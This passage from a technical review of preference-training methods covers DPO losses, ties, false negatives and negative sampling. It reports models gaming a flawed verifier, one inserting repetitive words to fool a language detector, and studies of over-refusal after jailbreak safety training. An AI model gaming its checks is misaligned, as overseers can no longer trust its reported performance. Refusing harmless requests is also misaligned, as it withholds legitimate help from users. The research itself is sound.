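where $S_t$ is the set of sampled answers that contain pattern $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that answer $y$ would have under a perfect verifier. A positive value means that answers with the pattern tend to be better than average. The phrase "to the result" had a value of 0.27, and rewarding it led to a plateau at 68% accuracy. "Reason step by" was about equally common before training but had a value of −0.13. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat the prompt instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 2%.

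### The verifier that rejected English

In the most extreme test of false negatives, the verifier rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. At first the verifier rejected nearly all correct answers, because the models normally replied in English. Accuracy still improved, but later than with the other false negatives. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the detector misidentify the language.

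Egashira and colleagues counted a correct sum as correct in any language, so by their measure this was only a delay. But someone who asks a question in English usually wants an answer in English. The verifier had taught Qwen a rule that nobody would want, which a graph of accuracy would not show. Studies that measure only accuracy may therefore miss much of the harm that false negatives do.

The models could recover their accuracy because reinforcement learning samples new answers during training. When Qwen happened to write a correct answer in Chinese, the verifier rewarded it. DPO on a fixed set of pairs offers no such feedback, because no one checks the responses that become more likely. Egashira and colleagues note that even reinforcement learning can't help if the verifier rejects every answer to questions in some subject.

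### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can be one-sided in its prompts as well as its responses. If every training prompt with a certain style or topic is paired with a refusal, the model may learn to refuse all such prompts, which is called over-refusal. The studies below mostly use supervised fine-tuning, which has no rejected responses, but their data has the same gap as the altered-caption data because no prompt similar to the unsafe ones gets a helpful answer.

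Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, worked with jailbreaks, prompts that use role-play or invented scenarios to obtain harmful answers. They sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 jailbreaks and kept the prompts that had fooled the model at least once but not every time. They then trained the model on its own safe responses to the hardest half of those prompts. In some runs, they added an equal number of harmless prompts written in the same style, with helpful answers. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

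| Training prompts | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless prompts in jailbreak style refused | Ordinary harmless prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

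Training on jailbreaks alone made the model refuse most harmless prompts that resembled them, and nearly a third of ordinary ones. The same amount of training on ordinary prompts had a much smaller effect, so fine-tuning in itself was not the cause. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data reduced the unnecessary refusals but let more jailbreaks through. In the mixed data, the hardest jailbreaks gave better protection than random ones but caused more refusals of harmless lookalikes. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters showed the same trade-off. Its refusal rate for harmless lookalikes rose from 14.3% to 90.0% after training on jailbreaks alone, but only to 66.2% with mixed data.

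### Which harmless examples help

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced over-refusal to the harmless parts of unsafe training prompts. A request for help stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet also mentions filing cabinets, offices and documents. When a model learns to refuse the request, those details can become cues for refusal too.

To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep everything else. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 modified to refuse less. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 3.6% of the cleaned prompts. After training on unsafe prompts alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included general harmless instructions, it refused 71.4% of the cleaned prompts and 45.4% of versions that GPT-4o had reworded to be much less similar to the training prompts. The model refused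 less often when prompts were less similar to those it was trained on, as one would expect if it had learned to refuse based on subject matter.

Xue and colleagues then used the cleaned prompts as training data, paired with helpful answers. The model refused less often with 248 of these matched examples than with about 22,000 general instructions. Refusals were 95.8% on arithmetic problems and 57.2% on ordinary user requests with the general instructions, compared with 1.0% and 21.1% with the matched examples. The model still refused more than before safety training, when it had turned down 5% of the ordinary requests. On one set of unsafe prompts, the share that got past its refusals also rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

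*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports a similar cause. Unsafe prompts and harmless prompts that sound unsafe have similar gradients, so training a model to refuse one kind makes it more likely to refuse the other. The paper proposes an extra stage before safety training, in which a contrastive loss separates the two kinds of prompt in the model's internal representations. This reduced over-refusal while preserving safety. Near-target negatives help here because the data includes prompts on both sides of the boundary between unsafe and harmless.

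The wording of refusals also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each response in a safety dataset into a standard refusal and an explanation of why the request is harmful. They found that the standard refusals made models rely on superficial cues, such as the word "shoot" in a question about taking photographs. A sentence like "I can't help with that" fits any unsafe prompt, so a model can learn to produce it without identifying the harm, whereas an explanation has to fit the specific request. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and kept safety comparable.

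## Equal pairs as a cause of reliance on surface features, and as a remedy

When both responses in a pair are equally good, their quality can't explain the label. A model can lower its loss on the pair only by using some other difference, such as wording or length. It may then rely on that difference in pairs where quality does matter.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from reward-model training. A prompt asked for the topic of a passage about early color film, and the reward model scored two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", at 7.469 and 7.719. A pipeline that pairs the highest-scored response with the lowest would therefore reject "Color cinematography", although the passage uses that phrase. The gap of 0.25 implies only a 56% preference for the other answer, but the Bradley–Terry loss would still widen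 the gap, with a weight of 0.44.

### Comparing responses with an anchor

Wang and colleagues compare each response with an anchor $V$ instead of with another response. The anchor is an estimate of the average reward that the language model's responses to that prompt will receive. Responses with a reward $R$ above the anchor form a positive set $C$, and those below it form a negative set $L$. The loss is the sum of two terms:

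$$\mathcal{L}_{+} = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y \in C}\log\frac{e^{R(y)}}{e^{V}+\sum_{y' \in C}e^{R(y')}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{-} = -\log\frac{e^{V}}{e^{V}+\sum_{y \in L}e^{R(y)}}.$$

The first term pushes the scores of good responses above the anchor, and the second pushes those of bad responses below it. In the example the anchor is 5.375, so both answers are positive. If they were the only positives, a training step would raise the lower score and slightly reduce the higher one. This would narrow the gap between them, which pairwise training would widen.

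However, the method may never take that step, because it skips any prompt without responses on both sides of the anchor. If the two answers really had the highest and lowest scores in their group, every response was above the anchor, so the method would not train the reward model on that prompt.

The example also works only because the anchor is too low. The group's true average lies between 7.469 and 7.719, and an anchor there would put the two answers on opposite sides. A filter drops responses close to the anchor, but it weakens during training and drops nothing after the halfway point. When Wang and colleagues used each group's actual average as the anchor, the reward model became much worse, perhaps partly because the average always splits a group of equally good answers.

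The table gives average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writing the responses where the method needs them:

| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Before further training | 76.0 |
| More training on fixed preference data | 76.4 |
| Highest-scored response paired with lowest | 76.1 |
| Group average as anchor | 68.6 |
| Learned anchor, full method | 77.3 |
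| Full method without the gradual filter | 76.6 |
| Full method without updating the language model | 76.5 |

The full method gained 1.3 points, but removing either the gradual filter or the updates to the language model eliminated more than half of that gain. The treatment of equal answers therefore can't account for all of it. The color-film pair is also only one example.

### Core and spurious features

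Even a pair with a clear winner may not show why it won. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large one. A reward model can fit this data perfectly by favoring red, and then choose a small red box over a large blue one. Hwang and colleagues address this by asking annotators to explain each preference.

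In this example, size is a core feature, which determines quality, and color is a spurious feature. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyze how DPO learns both kinds. They assume that a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features, apart from a constant for each prompt. Let $c$ and $s$ be the differences in core and spurious features between the chosen and rejected responses, and let $w_c$ and $w_s$ be the changes that training has made to the weights. The reward margin is

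$$m = \beta\,(w_c \cdot c + w_s \cdot s).$$

With one feature of each kind, and as long as margins stay small, the spurious weight settles at

$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s] - \mathbb{E}[cs]\,\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s^2] - \mathbb{E}[cs]^2}.$$

Reliance on the spurious feature can come from $\mathbb{E}[s]$, as when chosen responses are longer on average, or from $\mathbb{E}[cs]$, which reflects how differences in length vary with differences in quality. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce this reliance, because it leaves both averages unchanged. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes that balancing the average style of chosen and rejected responses removes only the $\mathbb{E}[s]$ source.

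The two contributions can cancel, and Moya and colleagues allow for this by saying that reliance arises "generically". If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and their rewards depend only on core features available to the model being trained, then $w_s$ is zero in the limit of unlimited data and full training. This is a standard property of logistic regression. So a correlation between length and quality is not enough by itself to make a model rely on length.

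The model can still rely on length if length influences the judges, or if it carries information about quality that the model can't get from the core features. It can also do so if training stops early, because the first training step moves each weight in proportion to the average difference in its feature between chosen and rejected responses. If chosen responses are longer on average, the model begins to favor length at that first step.

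### One label or both

In a tie, the core difference $c$ is zero. Writing $d$ for the spurious difference, the margin is $m = \beta\,w_s \cdot d$, so the model can change it only through the spurious weights. If the pair always has the same label, the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,d.$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it keeps adding weight in the direction of $d$, however large the margin.

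Now suppose that each response is the chosen one half the time. The average loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-m),$$

and since $\sigma(m)-\sigma(-m)=\tanh(m/2)$, its gradient is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d.$$

The average update is zero when the margin is zero and otherwise moves the margin back toward zero. At a margin of 2, a label that agrees with the model's preference strengthens it with a weight of 0.12, while the opposite label weakens it with a weight of 0.88. The two labels are equally likely, so on average the preference is weakened with a weight of 0.38. Each answer is a false negative half the time, but training on both labels teaches the model to treat the answers alike.

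The result for a pair with both labels doesn't depend on the log-linear assumption, because in any network the gradient of the loss is $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$ times the gradient of the margin. If a training batch contains our two refusals in both orders, their gradients cancel exactly at a margin of zero. This balanced loss has the same form as the Davidson loss for ties, so DPO can learn indifference without a new loss function. Chen and colleagues found that ties lowered DPO's performance, but each of their ties had only one label.

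Labeling each pair with a single coin flip gives weaker protection, because the labels cancel only across pairs that share the same surface difference, such as length. This may be why such labels didn't protect the models that Razin and colleagues trained on refusals.

### Adding ties to the training data

Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds equally good pairs with random labels to ordinary preference data. If ordinary pairs make up a share $\alpha$ of the mixture, and the spurious features vary independently and equally, the spurious weights shrink to at most

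$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\sigma_t^2}$$

of their former size. Here $\lambda$ is the average squared spurious difference in ordinary pairs, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the same quantity in ties. With 30% ties, the weights fall to 70% of their former size if the two quantities are equal, and to about 32% if the ties have five times as much spurious variation. The most useful ties therefore contain two answers that look very different.

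To test this in a language model, Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined each hotel's quality. Seven other details, including street number, building age and lobby size, did not affect quality but almost perfectly tracked it in the training data. The ties were pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality. In "informative" ties, one hotel had the most impressive surface details and the other had the least impressive, and the researchers chose the label at random.

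The table gives accuracy when better hotels still have more impressive details, when the details are unrelated to quality, and when better hotels have less impressive ones:

| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With 30% ties whose details tracked quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

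Informative ties improved accuracy under both changes without lowering it on familiar data. In a separate test with five runs per setting, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose by 11.4 points when ties made up 10% of the training data. Raising the share to 50% added another 10.9 points.

The models trained with ties also saw more data, but *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt that this explains the improvement. First, the two kinds of ties had different effects, even though there were equally many of each. Second, in an experiment with a small neural network, accuracy under reversed correlations stayed near 25% as the number of ordinary pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000, but reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of a sufficiently large training set.

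In the table, the model trained with informative ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was removed. This is puzzling, because a model that still slightly favored impressive details should do worst when the correlation is reversed. All of the ties had random labels, so the experiment tests the remedy but doesn't measure how much harm they would have done with consistently biased labels.

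### Choosing the most useful ties

A model learns nothing from a tie it already treats as equal, because its margin on that tie is zero. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore first train a model on ordinary pairs and measure its margin on each candidate tie. They keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction, then train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

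They justify this rule by deriving how much a small amount of training on each tie would reduce reliance on spurious features. An exact calculation needs the gradient and curvature of the loss. If the spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as the training data, however, the expected reduction is proportional to

$$m\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right).$$

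A tie with a margin of 2 should then help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5.

Moya and colleagues tested the rule on two tasks with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. The first task was a new version of the hotel task, with a complete hotel profile as each response. They made each tie by taking the better hotel's profile and replacing only its seven surface details. The second task used real pairs of one safe and one unsafe response, with blue diamond emojis inserted. In the training data, the safe response nearly always had more diamonds. Each tie paired the safe response, including its diamonds, with the same text without them. These altered answers show the model which changes don't matter, like the hard positives that helped CLIP.

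These are averages over three runs, with the last two rows showing how strongly a model still separates answers that differ only in surface features:

| Measure | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hotels: accuracy, correlation reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels: accuracy, correlation removed | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Emojis: accuracy, correlation reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
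| Emojis: accuracy, correlation removed | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Hotels: mean squared margin on new ties | 5.12 | 1.38 | 0.48 |
| Emojis: mean squared margin on new ties | 5.15 | 2.05 | 0.70 |

Without ties, accuracy on hotels was 30.5% with the correlation reversed and 73.4% with it removed. A model that had learned to prefer shabby hotels would also do well with the correlation reversed, but that preference wouldn't help with the correlation removed. The gains from adding ties in the second case therefore suggest that ties weakened the shortcut instead of reversing it.

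The margin rule worked about as well on hotels as a more compute-intensive estimate of each tie's effect, and better on emojis. Training on all 2,000 ties removed the emoji shortcut but also lowered accuracy on familiar data from 96.1% to 92.6%, since the number of diamonds had been a good clue there.

Adding the ties later was less effective. When Moya and colleagues took the model trained on ordinary pairs and continued training it with all 2,000 ties, its accuracy on reversed hotels rose to only 80.2%. Although its accuracy improved, the model separated equally good hotels more strongly than before, with its mean squared margin on new ties rising from 27.4 to 32.8.

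Selected ties also outperformed random ones in a repeat with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With 500 ties, the model scored 62.6% on reversed hotels when the ties were selected and 27.2% when they were random. On emojis, the scores were 71.1% and 63.4%. These numbers come from a single run.

### Knowing that two answers are equal

In both tasks, the researchers knew which features were spurious and could change them without affecting quality. Developers using ordinary preference data may not be able to do either. Thornley and colleagues suggest letting annotators say that two responses are about equally good, and using the ties that some companies already collect and discard. Another option is to have a model rewrite a response in many ways without changing its quality, then check the results. If the ties vary enough, the developer doesn't need to know in advance which spurious features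 the model uses.

Instead of labeling two nearly equal responses a tie, a developer could ask judges which is slightly better, but surface features are especially likely to sway such close decisions, and the resulting labels would then strengthen the shortcut. A developer could also build pairs in which the better response lacks the spurious feature. These pairs correct a shortcut faster than ties do, but only for features the developer can identify. Too many of them can also make the model avoid the feature, whereas balanced ties stop having an effect once the model is indifferent to it.

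Treating slightly unequal answers as equal does limited damage if the errors are random. Suppose 30% of the data are pairs treated as ties, and differences in quality are unrelated to differences in surface features. If the squared differences in quality among those pairs average a tenth of the average for ordinary pairs, the formula above implies that the core weights shrink by about 4%. The shrinkage rises to 30% if the supposed ties differ in quality as much as ordinary pairs do.

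Systematic mistakes are more serious. Suppose a judge calls two answers equal because it decides that the longer one's extra detail makes up for an error. Training then pushes $w_c \cdot c + w_s \cdot s$ toward zero for this pair. A model that puts positive weight on accuracy can bring the sum to zero by also putting positive weight on length, so it may learn the judge's trade-off between the two. In reply to a reader's objection, Thornley and colleagues accept that tie training can't correct for flaws in the best judgment available, though it can reduce reliance on cruder signs of quality.

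Selecting ties by margin could make this problem worse. If a model correctly prefers one of two answers that a judge has wrongly called equal, the pair will have a large margin and is more likely to be selected. Searches for hard negatives have the same weakness. The hotel and emoji pairs were equal by construction, so those experiments couldn't reveal this risk.

The experiments also measured how models rank or choose between given answers, but did not examine the text they write. A model could learn to treat "I can't help with that" and "I won't assist with this" alike while becoming less likely to write either.

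## Experiments with corrections to the preference loss and the choice of negatives

Training on ties requires knowing which answers are equally good. Without that knowledge, developers can change the loss so that false negatives do less harm, or change how they choose the rejected answers. Both ideas have counterparts in metric learning, but some of the corrections used there need many negatives for each example.

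One correction, the debiased loss, subtracts the expected contribution of false negatives. It also applies to recommendation systems, which learn from the products people choose and treat the rest as negatives. In *Trading Hard Negatives and True Negatives* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a film recommender with this subtraction did much better than the same system without it. Yang and colleagues could not derive the share of false negatives, so they tried values from 0 to 0.2. Some values improved the recommendations and others made them worse.

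This subtraction is poorly suited to preference pairs because each pair has only one negative, and the rate of false negatives is unknown and varies between prompts.

### Subtracting reversed labels

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, found a subtraction that works with a single pair. They assume that labeling errors reverse each label with the same known probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$. Swapping the two responses corrects a wrong label, so the method doesn't need to sample any others.

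Let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the DPO loss for the label as given. The loss for the opposite label is then $\ell(-m)$, and the robust DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

To see why this works, let $m$ be the margin under the correct label. The recorded label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise the margin changes sign. The average loss is

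$$\frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big]\,\ell(m) + \big[\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big]\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m),$$

which is the DPO loss on clean labels.

The correction makes training noisier. For a simplified model, Chowdhury and colleagues proved an error bound proportional to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels that are reversed. Matching the bound for clean data takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are reversed and 25 times as many when 40% are.

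### Label smoothing

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, adds the second term instead of subtracting it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

This is label smoothing, which replaces a certain label with a probability. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 1-\varepsilon$, so the margin has a finite target of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. Robust DPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the weight of each DPO update, while smoothing subtracts $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weights are:

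| Margin | DPO | Robust DPO | Label smoothing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.13 | −0.09 |

If our two refusals appear with only one label, robust DPO pushes them apart harder than DPO does and never stops. Its loss on that pair has no lower limit. The method relies on other, correctly labeled pairs to outweigh such mistakes. Label smoothing pushes the two refusals apart only until the margin reaches about 2.2, and pulls them back together if the margin grows larger.

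At $\beta = 0.1$, reaching the target margin of 2.2 still means changing the odds between the refusals by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The factor is 58 with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, and with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the odds do not change.

### What the two losses achieved

To compare the losses, Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large write four continuations for the opening of each film review. The goal was a positive review, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. They reversed 40% of the labels at random. In a second experiment, they used Anthropic-HH with its original labels and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, the best of four values they tried.

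The table gives the average reward for film reviews under direct training and under reinforcement learning with a reward model. The dialogue columns give the percentage improvement in win rate over the model before preference training.

| Loss | Reviews, direct training | Reviews, reinforcement learning | Dialogue, GPT-2 Large | Dialogue, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.78 | 22.2% | 45.8% |
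| Label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Robust | 0.99 | 0.94 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

With clean labels, ordinary training scored 0.99 on reviews, whether through a reward model or directly, so robust DPO fully made up for the reversed labels in direct training. Label smoothing helped the reward model but hurt DPO, possibly because reversed labels already give DPO a finite target. If every correct label is certain and 40% are then reversed, the average DPO loss is lowest at $\sigma(m) = 0.6$. Smoothing by another 40% moves this minimum to 0.52, which leaves hardly any preference to learn.

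The film-review experiment didn't test false negatives, because one response in every pair was clearly better. Chowdhury and colleagues had removed pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less before reversing any labels.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) sets a stricter standard for robustness, under which the influence of a reversed pair must vanish as the reward of one of its responses grows without limit. It shows that Dr. DPO, another loss for noisy preferences, does not meet this standard.

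### Why robust DPO doesn't fit ties

If chance decides which of two equally good refusals wins, each is equally likely to be labeled the winner, so $\varepsilon$ is one half and the robust loss divides by zero. Even a formula that avoided this division would have no correct winner to recover, because the two refusals are tied.

Mixing ties with ordinary pairs also disrupts the correction for reversed labels. Suppose 30% of pairs are ties with random labels and 10% of the other labels are reversed. The average error rate is $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.22$. If a developer uses this rate for the whole dataset, the average loss on the ordinary pairs becomes

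$$1.21\,\ell(m) - 0.21\,\ell(-m).$$

This loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training widens the margin without limit, even on correctly labeled pairs. On the ties, the robust loss averaged over both labels equals the DPO loss, so the correction does not help there.

Label smoothing can handle a tie, since $\varepsilon = 0.5$ gives the same loss as training on both labels. But the developer has to know which pairs are ties. If every pair gets the same $\varepsilon$, a refusal paired with dangerous instructions has the same target margin as a refusal paired with another refusal.

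### Penalizing a fall in the chosen response

Other losses limit the damage without estimating how many labels are wrong. DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{positive}} = -\log\sigma\Big(m - \lambda\max\big(0,\,-\beta\log\rho(y_w)\big)\Big),$$

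where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. While the penalty applies, the chosen response's gradient counts $1+\lambda$ times as much as the rejected one's.

In the earlier example with gradients of length 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.8, DPO made both responses less likely. With $\lambda = 1$, the chosen response would change by $2 \times 4 - 4.8 = 3.2$ and the rejected one by $2 \times 4.8 - 9 = 0.6$, so both would become more likely. This is good if both are acceptable refusals, but it would be a failure if the rejected response were dangerous.

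DPO-Positive's penalty stops once the chosen response is back at its original probability. The model can then keep lowering the loss by reducing the probability of the rejected response, and that probability can move to any other response. Cho and colleagues tested this on a small network, using four prompts with four possible responses each. DPO-Positive kept the chosen responses from becoming less likely, but for some prompts it raised the probability of responses outside the pair.

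The developers of Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter model for Polish, chose DPO-Positive after trying several other methods. According to *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025), they first had judge models score every response from 0 to 10. They discarded pairs whose scores were less than two points apart and swapped the labels when the rejected response had scored higher. Annotators then reviewed the data by hand. The filter would probably have removed our two refusals, so the loss was an added safeguard against bad pairs that the filter missed.

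### Limiting the reward for suppression

Bounded DPO, which Cho and colleagues propose, limits how much a model can gain by suppressing the rejected response. In the loss, it replaces that response's probability with a mixture of its probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. With $\lambda$ now standing for the trained model's share of the mixture, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bounded}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\big(\lambda\rho(y_l) + 1 - \lambda\big)\Big).$$

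The last logarithm can't fall below $\log(1-\lambda)$, even if the rejected response's probability falls to zero. At $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, reducing that probability to zero adds only 0.07 to the margin. The margin can grow further only if the chosen response becomes more likely.

The same limit protects the chosen response. At the start of training, both logarithms are zero. For a single pair, if the loss never rises above its starting value, then

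$$\rho(y_w) \;\ge\; \lambda\rho(y_l) + 1 - \lambda \;\ge\; 1-\lambda.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the chosen response therefore keeps at least half its original probability. This guarantee doesn't hold in ordinary training, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

The push against the rejected response also weakens. At $\lambda = 0.5$, it starts at half the strength of the push on the chosen response and drops to about a tenth once the rejected response has lost 90% of its probability. A false negative would therefore be penalized less than under DPO.

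However, Cho and colleagues also prove that the ideal model for a single pair gives the chosen response a probability of 1. They present this as an advantage over DPO, which can reach its minimum without favoring the chosen response at all. A probability of 1 makes sense for a problem with one correct answer, but if the chosen response to an unsafe prompt were "I can't help with that", the ideal model would always refuse in exactly those words.

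Cho and colleagues tested the losses on Qwen2.5 models, using UltraFeedback for instruction following and a reasoning dataset for mathematics:

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5 billion parameters | IFEval, 7 billion parameters | GSM8K, 0.5 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

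Bounded DPO scored highest in every column, but the gains are small and each comes from a single training run. With the larger model, its lead over DPO on IFEval amounts to about eight of the 541 prompts. The scores also don't show whether the models could still write the acceptable answers they had been trained to reject.

### Adjusting for uncertain rewards

A loss can also treat pairs differently depending on how doubtful they are. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) trained five reward models on overlapping parts of Anthropic-HH and used the disagreement among the models' scores for a response as its uncertainty, $u(y)$.

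Their additive version starts from a cautious goal, in which the model maximizes a response's reward minus its uncertainty. This leads to the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} = -\log\sigma\big(m + u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big).$$

Uncertainty about the chosen response weakens the update, as intended, but uncertainty about the rejected response strengthens it. If the rejected response may be a false negative, the update should be weaker. With an uncertainty of 0.2 for the chosen refusal and 1.2 for the rejected response, the initial weight rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

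The multiplicative version scales each reward separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mult}} = -\log\sigma\Big(e^{u(y_w)/\tau}\,\beta\log\rho(y_w) - e^{u(y_l)/\tau}\,\beta\log\rho(y_l)\Big).$$

The constant $\tau$ controls the strength of the adjustment. When both responses are equally uncertain, the adjustment works like a larger $\beta$ for that pair. Houliston and colleagues used $\beta = 0.6$, at which the logistic factor in DPO's gradient falls to 0.12 once the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have risen 28-fold. If uncertainty multiplies both rewards by 1.3, the factor reaches 0.12 after a 13-fold rise, so training separates the responses less.

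This penalty initially strengthens updates on uncertain examples, although Houliston and colleagues describe their penalties as weakening them. Before the first step, both log-ratios are zero and the logistic factor is one half, so multiplying the rewards by 1.3 makes the first update 30% larger. If only the rejected response is uncertain, the increase applies only to the part of the update that lowers that response's probability.

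They trained GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, and scored its answers with the reward models. The ambiguous prompts are the 50 whose original responses had the highest combined uncertainty:

| Training | All 500 prompts | 50 most ambiguous prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before preference training | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Additive, medium strength | 0.021 | −0.292 |
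| Additive, high strength | −0.015 | −0.086 |
| Multiplicative, medium strength | 0.099 | −0.083 |
| Multiplicative, high strength | 0.097 | −0.222 |

The multiplicative version did better than DPO on both sets at every strength tested. The evidence is weak because the same reward models supplied the uncertainties and judged the results. On average, these models agreed with only 67% of the human labels in the test data.

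Disagreement among reward models is also an unreliable sign of a false negative. If all five models give both refusals the same high score, the uncertainty is zero and the loss is identical to DPO's, so the correction would miss the clearest kind of tie.

### Why the top-ranked negative is risky in recommendation

A developer can keep the same loss and choose negatives differently. Recommender systems are useful for testing this because they use the same kind of pairwise loss and offer better evidence about which negatives are false. A customer may have ignored a product only because they never saw it. Researchers can create known false negatives by hiding some of the products a customer chose and treating them as negatives.

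Liu and Wang (2022) did this in *Bayesian Negative Sampling for Recommendation*, using film ratings. The higher the model scored an unseen film, the more likely it was to be a false negative, and the pattern became clearer as training continued. One would expect this from a good recommender, which is meant to find things people will like but haven't yet seen.

They also derived an estimate of the risk. Let $F$ be the share of unseen items that the model scores no higher than a given item, and $p$ the probability, before looking at the score, that the user would like it. Then

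$$P(\text{true negative}) = \frac{(1-F)(1-p)}{(1-F)(1-p) + Fp}.$$

If $p$ is 1%, an item in the middle of the ranking has a 99% chance of being a true negative. The chance falls to 50% at the top 1% of the ranking and to 9% at the top 0.1%. The hardest negative can therefore be the worst choice, though the exact figures depend on a simple assumption about how the scores of liked and disliked items are distributed.

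### Drawing from the top K

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE*, applied this reasoning to DPO. Their method, RoDPO, predicts the next product in an Amazon customer's history from the earlier ones, using product images and descriptions. The product that came next is the chosen response.

To choose the rejected response, the method scores the whole catalog, removes the chosen product and draws at random from a pool of the $K$ highest-scoring products that remain. The pool changes as the model learns. With the hardest-negative rule, the same false negative could be rejected every time the example comes up, until its score falls below another product's. With $K = 50$, each product in the pool has only a 2% chance of being drawn.

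In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next product with an ordinary classification loss. In the second, a frozen copy serves as the reference model, and training continues with both the classification loss and the DPO loss. The classification loss treats every product except the actual next one as a negative, so the method doesn't remove all false negatives from training.

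The table compares ways of choosing the rejected product on data for toys and games, with 19,412 customers and 11,924 products. NDCG@5 is the counterpart of nDCG@10 for the top five recommendations, and MRR@5 averages the reciprocal of its rank, counting zero if it isn't in the top five:

| Rejected product | NDCG@5 | MRR@5 |
|---|---:|---:|
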